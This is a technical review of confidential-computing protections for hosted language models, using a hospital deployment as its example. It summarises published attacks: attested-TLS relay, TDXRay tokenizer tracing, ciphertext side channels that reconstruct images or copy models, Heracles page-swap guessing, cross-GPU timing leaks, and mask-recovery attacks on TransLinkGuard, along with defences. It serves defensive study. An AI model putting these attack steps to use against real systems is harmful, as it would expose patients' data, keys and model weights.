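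The manufacturers have described the limits of their products accurately, but the researchers have the better argument about what a customer needs. An interposer is an unlikely threat if the hospital trusts the provider to guard its server rooms. But if the hospital bought confidential computing because it does not trust the provider, Intel's and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks removes much of the protection it paid for.

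### Binding the CPU and GPU reports together

A borrowed GPU report works because the hospital checks two reports that could come from different machines. Combined attestation is meant to show that the CPU, the CVM and the GPUs belong together. For example, a CVM could put a hash of its GPU's report in the 64 bytes of a TDX report that software can fill freely. The hospital would then reject any other GPU report, as long as the CVM's software had checked that it shared session keys with this GPU.

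Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for the result of such a check. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a single signed result for a TDX CVM and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user should release secrets only if every part is trustworthy and bound to the others. An optional field records whether the parts are provably bound, as true, false or unknown. The result also includes a temporary key, which the hospital could use to encrypt the model's decryption key so that only the verified system can read it.

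The proposal is an early draft that was due to expire on 22 November 2026. It specifies how to report that the parts are bound, but not how to prove it. It also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check, and that the GPUs do not exchange confidential data over links such as NVLink. The hospital's model falls outside this basic scenario because it needs several GPUs that exchange confidential data over such links.

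Binding would make TEE.fail harder to use but would not stop it, because combined attestation still depends on the CPU report being reliable. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could attach a genuine confidential GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, then sign a false CPU report that names that GPU. The two reports would match, and the attacker could still read every prompt in the virtual machine's memory. Binding would also fail to detect DDRop's forged measurement, because the malicious CVM and its GPU really would be part of the same machine.

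### Proving where a machine stands

An ordinary attestation report identifies the processor and its software but not where the processor is. If the hospital knew its server was in a well-guarded data centre, it would have less reason to worry about interposers. Chuang and colleagues observe that several blockchain services began adding location checks after TEE.fail.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts with and signs them. The cloud provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres. The hospital compares the TPM's signed record with the CVM's attestation report to check that both describe the same machine.

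The comparison has to withstand what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs the CVM on a computer at home and forwards all requests for the TPM to a server in a respectable data centre. Both signatures would be genuine. To prevent this when a customer rents a whole server, the method links the two reports in a chain:

1. As the server starts, Intel's TXT technology records hashes of the host's software in the physical TPM. This includes the program that provides a virtual TPM to the CVM.
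2. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if these hashes match the approved software.
3. The CVM includes a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation report.
4. The hospital checks both signatures, the provider's certificate and the nonce. It also checks that the two reports contain the same measurements of the CVM's software.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system on rented TDX servers in Google Cloud and proved mathematically that it resists this relaying even if the attacker controls all the host's software. On an ordinary rented CVM, the provider operates the virtual TPM, so the proof depends more on the provider's honesty. The researchers could not use SEV-SNP in the same way because its reports measure the software only at launch.

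The proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures and that the provider does not tamper with its own machines. TEE.fail breaks the first assumption if the attacker has stolen a key from any accepted processor, wherever that processor is. The hospital could close this gap by accepting reports only from specific processors it knows are in a secure building, a stricter alternative that Chuang and colleagues suggest. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines.

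The second assumption is harder to replace. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but a bribed technician has different incentives. The technician could install an interposer inside the approved data centre without invalidating the proof of location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes certifying which organisation a machine belongs to. This also helps only if that organisation keeps attackers away from the machine.

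### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

An accurate attestation report about a secure machine doesn't protect the hospital's data if the data goes to a different machine. The hospital connects over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation, so the hospital can check the CVM as it connects. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that common versions of this method let an attacker divert the connection.

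Suppose the CVM creates a temporary TLS key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. An attacker who has obtained the private key can impersonate the CVM from another machine without forging a report or altering the CVM. When the hospital connects to that machine, the attacker requests a fresh report from the real CVM and passes it on. The report is genuine and contains the right key, so the hospital accepts it and sends patients' notes over the encrypted connection to the attacker's machine.

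Researchers examined seven ways of linking an attestation report to a connection during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens the connection. The links used values such as random numbers from the client, the server's public key, and combinations of the two. The researchers tested them with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. A draft published by the IETF (2026), the organisation that develops internet standards, reports a formal proof that all seven are insecure.

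According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI workloads, has the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk but no complete workaround.

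The attack on Cocos AI requires the attacker to extract the temporary private key from the CVM. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, this takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. TEE.fail makes such a theft more plausible, since it recovered private keys from a running CVM and an enclave. An attacker with one stolen key could then redirect future prompts without gaining lasting access to the CVM.

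Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of building the connection, not the hardware or remote attestation, despite headlines suggesting that attestation itself was broken beyond repair. Anjuna sells confidential computing products, but its distinction is sound. The researchers' message to the IETF's TLS group, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, traces the problem to reports that are not tied to the connection through an exporter, a value that both ends compute from that connection's secrets. If the CVM's report contained this value, an attacker could not reuse the report on a different connection.

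The IETF draft concludes that attestation during the handshake alone may be unable to protect the application's data, which favours attesting after the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library. The tests used a CVM based on CSV, a technology from the Chinese processor company Hygon. For a hospital that already runs vLLM behind an ordinary TLS connection, an addition like this would be easier to adopt than a new protocol.

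## What a hostile host can infer without decrypting anything

A hypervisor that cannot decrypt a CVM's memory still has to manage it. It decides when the CVM runs and where each page of its memory goes, and it shares the processor's caches with the CVM. It can therefore observe which pages the CVM uses and in what order. On AMD hosts without ciphertext hiding, it can also watch the ciphertext change. Researchers have used these side channels to recover prompts, images and passwords. Most of their experiments ran the victim's software entirely on the CPU, and none tested confidential GPU mode.

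### Watching a CVM touch its memory

On a TDX machine, the hypervisor cannot edit a CVM's address tables, but it can disconnect and reconnect pages of the CVM's memory with two commands that Intel provides, as *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* explains. Hypervisors use these commands for legitimate tasks, such as moving a running CVM to another server.

A hostile hypervisor can unmap a range of the CVM's pages. When the CVM tries to access one of them, the processor stops it and reports which page it tried to access to the hypervisor. The hypervisor records the page, maps it again and lets the CVM run until it tries to access another unmapped page. By repeating this, the hypervisor builds an ordered list of the pages the CVM used.

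A page holds 4,096 bytes, so this list is often too coarse to reveal a secret. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) narrowed each access down to 64 bytes by also checking the processor's cache, which stores data in lines of that size. If the host tries to read a CVM's private memory, it gets only zeros, but the read takes longer if the CVM has recently used that line. On a Xeon 6 processor, such a read took more than 150 clock cycles longer than the usual 350 or so.

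TDXRay also introduces a method that needs no timer, and uses it by default. Some Intel processors can group memory operations into a transaction, which they cancel if another program interferes. If the host reads a cache line within a transaction and the processor cancels the transaction, the CVM probably had that line in its cache.

TDXRay runs inside the host's kernel, so the attacker needs privileged access to the host but not physical access or any cooperation from the CVM. TDXRay worked on all three Xeon processors that Hornetz and colleagues tested, from the fourth generation to Xeon 6.

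### How a vocabulary lookup reveals a word

Encrypting memory does not hide a word if the word's location is enough to identify it. This happens when a language model's software converts a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a vocabulary. To avoid searching the whole vocabulary, the software computes a short number, called a hash, from each piece. The hash selects one of many short lists, and the software goes through that list until it finds the piece.

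Suppose a toy vocabulary has three lists, and the hash is the remainder when a word's number of letters is divided by 3. List 0 contains "has" on page 12, "asthma" on page 47 and "cancer" on page 31, in that order. List 1 contains "patient" on page 8. For the prompt "patient has cancer", the host would observe the following:

| Word | List | Pages the software touches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
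| patient | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| has | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| cancer | 0 | 12, 47, 31 | 31 |

The vocabulary and the hash function are public, so the host can read the prompt from the last column. If the patient had asthma instead, the last search would have stopped at page 47. The host can also tell where one search ends and the next begins, because the software accesses another specific page after every search.

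In real vocabularies, each memory page holds many tokens. The vocabulary of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page. The host can usually narrow these down to one or two by using 64-byte cache lines. If two remain, it can often choose between them by checking which one belongs to the list that the software was searching.

All of this happens on the CPU before the prompt reaches the bounce buffer. Hornetz and colleagues ran the model on the CPU too, but argue that the attack would still work if the model ran on a GPU. Their reasoning is sound, because confidential GPU mode protects the tokens only after the CVM has produced them.

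### What TDXRay recovered

Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a program for running language models, in a CVM with one processor core. They used the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. The host observed each prompt only once. In one test, the prompts were 500 questions from a public dataset, and the researchers used another language model to pick out the prompt from the recovered fragments. In a second test, they used 500 invented customer profiles and searched the raw fragments for personal details.

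| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with a similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score is higher when fewer characters must be changed to turn the recovered text into the original. Many errors were small, such as a slash in place of a full stop. While the host monitored the process, converting a question into tokens took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

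These figures apply only if the attacker already knows where each token is stored in the CVM's physical memory. To find out, the attacker sends prompts that repeat a chosen token about 10 times, then about 20 times, and looks for a page whose accesses double. A third prompt without the token helps rule out other pages. Finding all 2,175 pages for Llama took about six hours. These locations stay valid until the program restarts.

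Frequent restarts would be a weak defence. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that testing 50 tokens at a time would reduce the number of prompts from about 4,000 to 120, though they did not measure how long this would take.

The attacker must also be able to send prompts to the victim's server. Anyone can do this on a public chatbot, but the hospital's private server would require a staff account or another means of access. Attacking vLLM would take further work, because it may arrange its vocabulary differently and it handles many requests at once.

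The model's answers may leak too. The software converts each output token back into text by looking it up in a table, and the position in the table identifies the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect the output to be as vulnerable as the prompt, but did not test it.

### Hiding the lookups

The researchers notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement from April, that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* (2026), classed the techniques as known behaviour outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same time whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

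Software can fix the problem, as Intel says, but the hospital did not write its tokenizer and would have to wait for someone else to change it. Popular tokenizers are designed for speed, with lookups that depend on the text.

One remedy is a data-oblivious map, a table whose memory accesses look the same whichever entry the software looks up. Hornetz and colleagues put the Llama vocabulary in such a map and timed 100,000 lookups. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, the lookups for a 500-token prompt would take 5 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time a large model takes to answer.

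The map stores every token in a slot of the same size. Smaller slots make the map faster but can't hold longer tokens. In a large sample of Wikipedia text, 0.045% of tokens were too long for 16-byte slots, and about 10% were too long for 8-byte slots.

The researchers measured only the map and did not build a complete oblivious tokenizer. The number of lookups would still depend on the prompt, so the host could estimate the prompt's length. To hide the length too, the software would have to pad every prompt to a fixed length or make the same number of lookups each time.

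Other defences remain untested. The CVM could watch for the unusual number of page faults and cache misses that tracing causes. Intel could let customers turn off the two commands for disconnecting and reconnecting pages, since many CVMs do not need them. This would stop the page tracing, but stopping all of the cache measurements would require changes to the hardware.

### Images and models from unchanged ciphertext

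Watching memory accesses reveals little about the calculations inside a typical neural network, because the network uses the same addresses in the same order for every input. But the values it writes do change, and deterministic encryption lets an attacker see when a value stays the same. On Intel hosts, the attacker needs a device on the memory bus, like the one Chuang and colleagues built for TEE.fail, to read the ciphertext. On AMD hosts, the hypervisor can normally read it with software.

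Many neural networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer computes −3, 2, −1 and 5, applies ReLU, and writes 0, 2, 0 and 5 to memory that already contains zeros. The ciphertext stays the same after the first and third writes and changes after the other two. The host learns which results were zero but not the values 2 and 5.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to reconstruct images that users had sent to a model in a TEE. The attacker first sends their own images to the model and records the resulting patterns. They train a neural network to turn a pattern into a blurred image, then use a generative model to add realistic detail. The attacker does not need to know the victim model's structure or weights.

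To measure the quality, the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original and 99 other images of the same class, and checked whether the original was the closest match. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time. For models running in PyTorch, they found:

| Input | How they recorded the writes | Original was the closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Face photos | Every write, simulated | 70.1% |
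| Chest X-rays | Every write, simulated | 63.9% |
| Face photos, larger model | Last write on each page | 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays, larger model | Last write on each page | 26.1% |

The simulated results are less certain because the tool for recording every write on an AMD host did not work with current firmware. The researchers imitated it with Intel's Pin, a program that logs another program's memory writes. For the last two rows, they used CipherLeak, an existing tool for AMD hosts that records less detail.

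The reconstructed X-rays were also imperfect evidence of a patient's illness. In the CipherLeak test, the victim model gave the same diagnosis for the reconstruction as for the original 50.6% of the time, compared with the 7% expected from guessing among 14 diseases. Because a generative model fills in missing detail, a convincing image could show features that the patient does not have.

The earlier *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of leak to copy what a model can do, without recovering its actual weights. The attack records the ciphertext pattern from a single run, and a specially trained neural network uses it to generate weights for a new model that performs the same task. The attacker needs to know what type of input the victim accepts, but does not have to send it any queries.

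The generated models were 77% to 97% accurate on tasks with two classes, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. A task with more classes requires at least one recorded run for each class. With ten classes, a single generated copy of an image model was 68% to 73% accurate. A vote among 21 copies raised accuracy to between 91% and 94%.

HyperTheft targeted small models that classify images or predict share prices, and selected layers of a larger image model. Most of the traces again came from simulation. These results do not show that an attacker could copy the hospital's 70-billion-parameter language model, which chooses each token from a large vocabulary.

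Both attacks also targeted calculations on the CPU. In confidential GPU mode, the layers run in protected device memory, where the host should be unable to read even ciphertext. The attacks should therefore fail against those layers, but could still apply to any part of a model that runs in the CVM. Ciphertext can also leak text. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to obtain information about tokens from a language model that skips some of its calculations.

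### Heracles: testing guesses by moving pages

CipherSteal and HyperTheft depend on a program writing the same value twice. Heracles (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) instead lets the hypervisor test guesses about a CVM's data.

Because AMD's ciphertext depends on the data's location, a guess and a matching secret normally look different in encrypted form. But the hypervisor can ask the PSP to move a CVM's page, and the hardware then encrypts the page again for its new address. The attack works as follows:

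1. The attacker gets a guess into the CVM's memory, for example as incoming data.
2. The hypervisor records the ciphertext of the secret.
3. It has the PSP swap the page containing the guess with the page containing the secret.
4. If the guess now produces the ciphertext that the secret had at the same address, the guess is correct.

Guessing a whole 16-byte block at once would take about 1.7 × 10^38 attempts on average. The attack becomes practical when the attacker catches a program copying data one byte at a time. If the attacker knows the other bytes in the block, the block has only 256 possible values, so recovering all 16 bytes one by one takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

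Schlüter and colleagues used the method to recover passwords typed into sudo and bash, keys from the encryption library mbedTLS, cookies from a web server, and kernel memory. The attack requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access. The researchers did not test it on a CVM with a GPU. If the driver copied a 32-byte session key one byte at a time, an attacker would need at most 8,192 guesses to recover it, by the same calculation, but nobody has shown that an attacker could observe the driver copying a key this way.

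The researchers reported Heracles to AMD in January 2025. In May, AMD published a firmware feature that can restrict page moves, but described it as a planned update rather than a response to the attack. The restriction makes it harder for a cloud company to rearrange memory efficiently.

### Ciphertext hiding and its limits

AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the CVM's encrypted memory, which is the other ability Heracles needs. It should also prevent an AMD hypervisor from collecting the patterns that CipherSteal and HyperTheft use. AMD introduced it with Zen 5, so older EPYC processors lack it.

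The feature's effect on speed is unclear. Schlüter and colleagues could not measure it because the hardware, firmware or BIOS of their Zen 5 machines did not support the feature. The hospital should check that the feature is enabled on its server rather than assume so from the processor's name.

Ciphertext hiding also leaves the order of memory accesses visible. TDX hides ciphertext from the host, yet TDXRay could still recover prompts. A device on the memory bus can bypass ciphertext hiding, as TEE.fail demonstrated on Zen 5.

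### The size and timing of GPU transfers

Gu and colleagues studied the data paths of confidential GPU mode and found that it leaves the size and timing of transfers visible. The host could therefore estimate that a 2,000-byte transfer contains about 500 tokens. It might also estimate the length of an answer by counting the small transfers that occur while the model produces it. If vLLM handled several requests at once, their traffic would be harder to separate.

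Padding could hide the length of prompts while adding little transfer time. Padding the 2,000-byte prompt to 16,384 bytes would add about 4 microseconds at the 4 GB per second NVIDIA measured for encrypted transfers. The host could still infer the length from the GPU's calculation time, because longer prompts usually take longer to process.

Someone who does not control the host can measure delays instead. Two attacks from before confidential GPU mode, Invisible Probe (2021) and LockedDown (2022), measured delays caused by congestion in a shared PCIe switch and on the link between a host and its GPU. These delays show when another program is moving data, and sometimes how much.

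### A neighbour on a different GPU

Customers with separate GPUs can still affect each other's timing, because the GPUs may share the host's memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one customer can use this effect to estimate the length of the answers from another customer's model. The attacker doesn't need root privileges or access to the victim's model.

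The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads a small pinned buffer in main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, both GPUs compete for the same memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the memory modules. The IOMMU adds to this competition because it must look up where the victim's data should go. On one server, the attacker's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds, and they took 336 nanoseconds longer while a test program was writing. With a real language model, the slowdown was only a few nanoseconds.

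Longer answers slow the attacker's reads for longer. When the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended, the estimated lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For the three larger models tested, this worked on only six of nine fresh runs, and it failed when requests were a second or less apart.

The attacker could sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. The guesses were 95.5% accurate for a small Qwen model, with refusals and answers weighted equally. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused the test prompts.

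Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to communicate at 20 bits per second with few errors. At that rate, a program on the victim's GPU could leak a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds.

These attacks worked on models that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. The signal disappeared when writes averaged less than about 2 GB per second. Song and colleagues found no leak from vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that stores some of a model's working data in main memory, probably because LMCache writes in short bursts. The hospital's model fits in its GPUs' own memory, so it would be a poor target for these attacks.

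The researchers did not test confidential GPU mode. They found no signal from ordinary transfers through bounce buffers, which suggests the mode might weaken the channel, but its encrypted transfers could behave differently.

A cloud company can almost eliminate the leak by giving customers GPUs and memory on separate memory controllers. In the server test, this reduced the slowdown from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal on the one machine where the researchers could try it, but doing so would let GPU attacks such as GeForge reach all of the host's memory.

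The victim can also pad its memory use so that different tasks access the same amount of memory. Song and colleagues tested this against an attacker who retrained on the padded traffic. With 64 MiB of padding, the attacker's accuracy in telling two tasks apart fell from 96% to 70%. With 256 MiB, it fell to 47%, no better than guessing. The program has to keep using all of that memory, and the researchers did not measure how much this would slow a real model.

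## Ways to reduce the dependence on the host, and what they cost

Confidential GPU mode removes only part of the host from the trusted computing base. Other defences remove different parts:

| Defence | What the hospital can stop trusting | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU mode | The provider's operating system and hypervisor, and the PCIe link | The CPU, its memory modules, all software in the CVM, and the GPU |
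| Trusted I/O | The same parts, with no bounce buffer | The same parts |
| A GPU that guards its own memory tables | The GPU driver as well | The GPU, and the machine that holds the keys |
| An accelerator that decrypts the client's data itself | The whole host | The accelerator and the client's own computers |
| Masked offloading | The GPU | The CPU's TEE and the masking scheme |
| Memory with freshness checks | The memory modules and the wires to them | The CPU |

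CloakLM, which scatters weights across device memory, is not in the table because it still trusts the host's system software.

### Trusted I/O

Trusted I/O lets the CPU admit an approved device to a CVM's private memory, so that data no longer has to pass through a bounce buffer. It builds on the TDISP protocol, which Intel implements as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO. In outline, a GPU would gain access as follows:

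1. **Device authentication.** A trusted component of the host's processor asks the GPU for its certificate and for measurements of its firmware. On Intel machines this component is the TDX module, and on AMD machines it is the PSP.
2. **Link encryption.** The processor and the GPU agree on keys for encryption circuits at the two ends of the PCIe link. These circuits encrypt everything that crosses the link.
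3. **Locking.** The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the CVM, and the GPU locks its configuration. If the host later changes a protected setting, the GPU leaves its trusted state.
4. **Acceptance.** The CVM checks the GPU's certificate, measurements and configuration, and then accepts or rejects it.
5. **Direct access.** The CPU allows the GPU's DMA requests to reach the CVM's private memory. The memory controller decrypts the data as it leaves memory, and the link circuits encrypt it again for the journey to the GPU.

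The hospital's 2,000-byte prompt would then go straight from private memory to the GPU. The host could no longer collect the prompt's ciphertext from shared memory. The driver would not need its own keys for the transfer, so an attacker who could read only a small part of the CVM's memory would find no such key there.

However, the CPU still controls all access. It is one endpoint of the encrypted link, and its IOMMU must block all other devices from private memory, a check that BreakFAST disabled on AMD processors. An attacker who controlled the CVM could still order the GPU to return the weights, and trusted I/O would speed up the transfer.

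Deployment has been slow because the CPU, GPU, firmware, hypervisor and drivers must all support the protocol. In June 2026, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping for their server's combination of a recent Intel Xeon 6 processor and eight B200 GPUs. It is unclear whether any cloud company had begun renting out GPUs with trusted I/O by December. A hospital should ask to see trusted I/O working with the exact CPU, GPU and driver it plans to use, because a processor's feature list covers only one part of the chain.

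### Graviton: a GPU that checks its driver

On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes the tables that determine which program can use which part of device memory. A malicious driver can therefore give one program access to another's data. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed moving this decision into the GPU.

The driver still chooses where to put data, but it can change the tables only through the GPU's command processor, which receives commands. The command processor records each 4 KB page's owner in memory that neither the host nor ordinary GPU programs can reach. It will not map a page that belongs to another owner or release a page without an authorisation code from its owner, and it clears each page before another program can use it. The record takes up about 0.2% of device memory.

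The user's software and the command processor use a shared key to encrypt and authenticate commands, and a counter prevents the host from dropping, repeating or reordering them. This removes the driver from the trusted computing base, whereas NVIDIA's confidential mode requires trusting a driver inside the CVM to manage the GPU's tables.

Where the user keeps the key determines how much Graviton depends on the host. Graviton lets the user's software, which holds the key, run in a CPU TEE or on a machine at the user's own site. If the software runs in a CPU TEE, an attacker who breaks the TEE gets the key. If it runs at the user's site, no cloud CPU needs the key, but the user's machine has to send every GPU command over the network. That could be slow for a language model, which needs a new round of commands for each token.

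Graviton needed changes to the GPU, so Volos and colleagues emulated them in software on a GeForce GTX Titan Black. The emulated version slowed three test programs by 17% to 33%. The 17% figure, for a small image classifier, assumes a hypothetical circuit for decrypting commands. Most of the slowdown came from doing the encryption in software. A secure copy of 64 MB took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for an ordinary copy. The slowdown should be much smaller on a GPU with encryption circuits.

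Side channels can also expose data even if the key stays secret. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) criticised proposals for GPU TEEs for leaving these channels open, and demonstrated a side-channel attack.

### Sending data that only the accelerator can decrypt

Microsoft Research and the British chip company Graphcore removed the dependence on the host's CPU as well. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes security extensions for the IPU, Graphcore's AI accelerator. The peer-reviewed version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, followed in 2023. Unlike Graviton, the extensions have been built into a chip, the GC200, where they take up less than 1% of the area.

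Suppose several hospitals want to train a model together on a rented IPU:

1. The model's developer compiles it into a complete IPU program on a trusted computer and encrypts the program. Each hospital prepares and encrypts its own patient data.
2. The host stores the encrypted files and asks a security chip on the IPU's board to start a protected session. The IPU erases its memory and shuts the host out.
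3. The security chip signs a report on its firmware, the IPU's settings and the planned job. The developer and the hospitals check it.
4. Each of them sends the security chip a decryption key, encrypted so that the host cannot read it. They can then go offline.
5. Circuits in the IPU decrypt the program and data as they arrive over PCIe. The program checks the number of each block, so the host cannot replay blocks or change their order.
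6. When training ends, the IPU encrypts the finished model for the people who are supposed to receive it.

A client can therefore send data that only the accelerator decrypts, so the host needs no TEE. The host in the tests had older Intel Xeon processors without one. An attack on AMD's or Intel's memory protection would not reveal the data to the cloud company, because the host handles only ciphertext.

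The IPU suits this approach unusually well. Its compiler fixes the order of all computations and data transfers in advance, so the host makes no decisions that could affect the result. The GC200 also has about 900 MB of on-chip memory, which an attacker would find very hard to tap. On a GPU, by contrast, host software directs the work as it runs, so Vaswani and colleagues argue that users must trust that software to some extent.

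The extra security added little to the running time of long jobs. Vaswani and colleagues trained image classifiers on a single IPU running at reduced speed. With the extra security, the largest model, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, or 3% longer. The smallest, ResNet-20, had an overhead of 58%, almost all of it from loading keys into the encryption circuits. The encrypted transfers accounted for only 1.3% of the overhead.

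The prototype had gaps that matter for a real deployment. The security chip was separate from the IPU, so someone with physical access could intercept keys on the wires between them. Links between IPUs were unencrypted, and the prototype skipped a planned check of the decrypted program's hash.

### What would have to leave the CPU

The experiments covered training only. Vaswani and colleagues left answering requests to future work, and suggested pairing the IPU with a CPU TEE for it, which would bring back the dependence on the CPU. To run the hospital's language model without trusting the host, someone would have to move several of the CPU's current jobs:

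| Job that vLLM or the driver does on the CPU | Where it could go |
|---|---|
| Decrypting the doctor's request | The accelerator |
| Converting text to tokens and back | The doctor's computer |
| Preparing the programs that the accelerator runs | The developer's computer, in advance |
| Deciding who can use which device memory | The accelerator, as in Graviton |
| Choosing each new token from the model's results | The accelerator |
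| Queueing requests | The host, which would handle them as ciphertext |

Some of these moves are easy. The token conversion table is small enough to store on a doctor's computer. Moving the conversion there would also stop TDXRay, but the host would still learn the size and timing of each request.

Other ways to reduce the dependence on the host are harder because serving software constantly regroups requests as they arrive and allocates memory to conversations of unknown length. An accelerator that did not trust the host would have to check each of these decisions itself. Memory is another obstacle for the IPU. Holding the hospital's 140 GB of weights on the chips would take more than 150 GC200s, and the model's data would cross the unencrypted links between them.

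These difficulties help explain why Wang and Oswald found that most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver. Manufacturers also have little reason to redesign an accelerator if customers can buy a CPU with a TEE. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that hardware changes take a long time to reach production, and they designed Honeycomb, a GPU TEE built in software, partly to avoid that delay.

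### Keeping the model in the CPU's TEE

The opposite approach is to trust the CPU but not the accelerator. The simplest version uses no accelerator. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models entirely in Intel TEEs. With the 7-billion-parameter model on one processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with the same machine without virtualization or a TEE, and the model still produced text faster than people read.

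The 70-billion-parameter model, the same size as the hospital's, needed the memory of two processors and missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token. A CPU-only server would have no PCIe traffic or GPU session keys to protect, but every attack on the CPU's TEE would expose the weights as well as the prompts.

### Masked offloading

Masked offloading keeps the secrets in a CPU TEE but gives an untrusted GPU most of the arithmetic. The TEE adds random numbers, called a mask, to the data before sending it, then removes the mask's effect from the answer.

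Suppose a step of the model multiplies the values 3 and 5 by the weights 2 and 4 and adds the results, which gives 26. The TEE adds the mask (10, 7) to the values and sends the GPU 13 and 12. The GPU returns 13 × 2 + 12 × 4 = 74. The mask contributes 10 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 48 to that result, so the TEE subtracts 48 and gets 26. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original if the mask is truly random.

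Calculating the mask's effect takes as many multiplications as the original step, so the TEE would save no work by using the GPU if it used a new mask each time. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured the delay on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. With new masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a 128-token prompt.

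A faster method is to prepare a few masks (for example, ten) and their effects in advance, then mix them in random proportions for each request. This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. Across the settings tested, using new masks was 37 to 55 times slower than mixing prepared ones.

### Why reused masks fail

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that these mixtures are not random enough. Suppose the TEE has only one prepared mask, (10, 7), and multiplies it by a random number each time. Every mask is then a multiple of (10, 7), such as (20, 14) or (30, 21). For any of these masks, 7 times the first number minus 10 times the second is zero. If the attacker applies the same formula to the masked data (13, 12), the mask cancels out and the result is 91 − 120 = −29. The secret values (3, 5) give the same result, since 7 × 3 − 10 × 5 = −29.

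The same principle applies to ten prepared masks, though the attacker needs a larger formula. In Llama 3 8B, each mask in the attacked step has 14,336 numbers, but all mixtures of the ten masks lie in a ten-dimensional space. The attacker can filter out those ten dimensions and keep nearly everything else.

The main target was a scheme called TransLinkGuard, which protects a company's model on a customer's device. It stores the weights in a secret shuffled order and keeps the order in the TEE. The attacker controls the host and knows how the scheme works:

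1. The attacker gives the TEE a row of zeros to mask. The TEE returns the mask alone, in shuffled form.
2. After slightly more than ten such requests, the attacker has enough masks to build the filter.
3. The attacker sends rows that contain a single 1, one for each position. After filtering, each result shows where the shuffle moved that position.
4. The attacker uses the recovered order to put the weights back in place, then repeats the process for the next layer.

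| Model | Requests needed for one secret order | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
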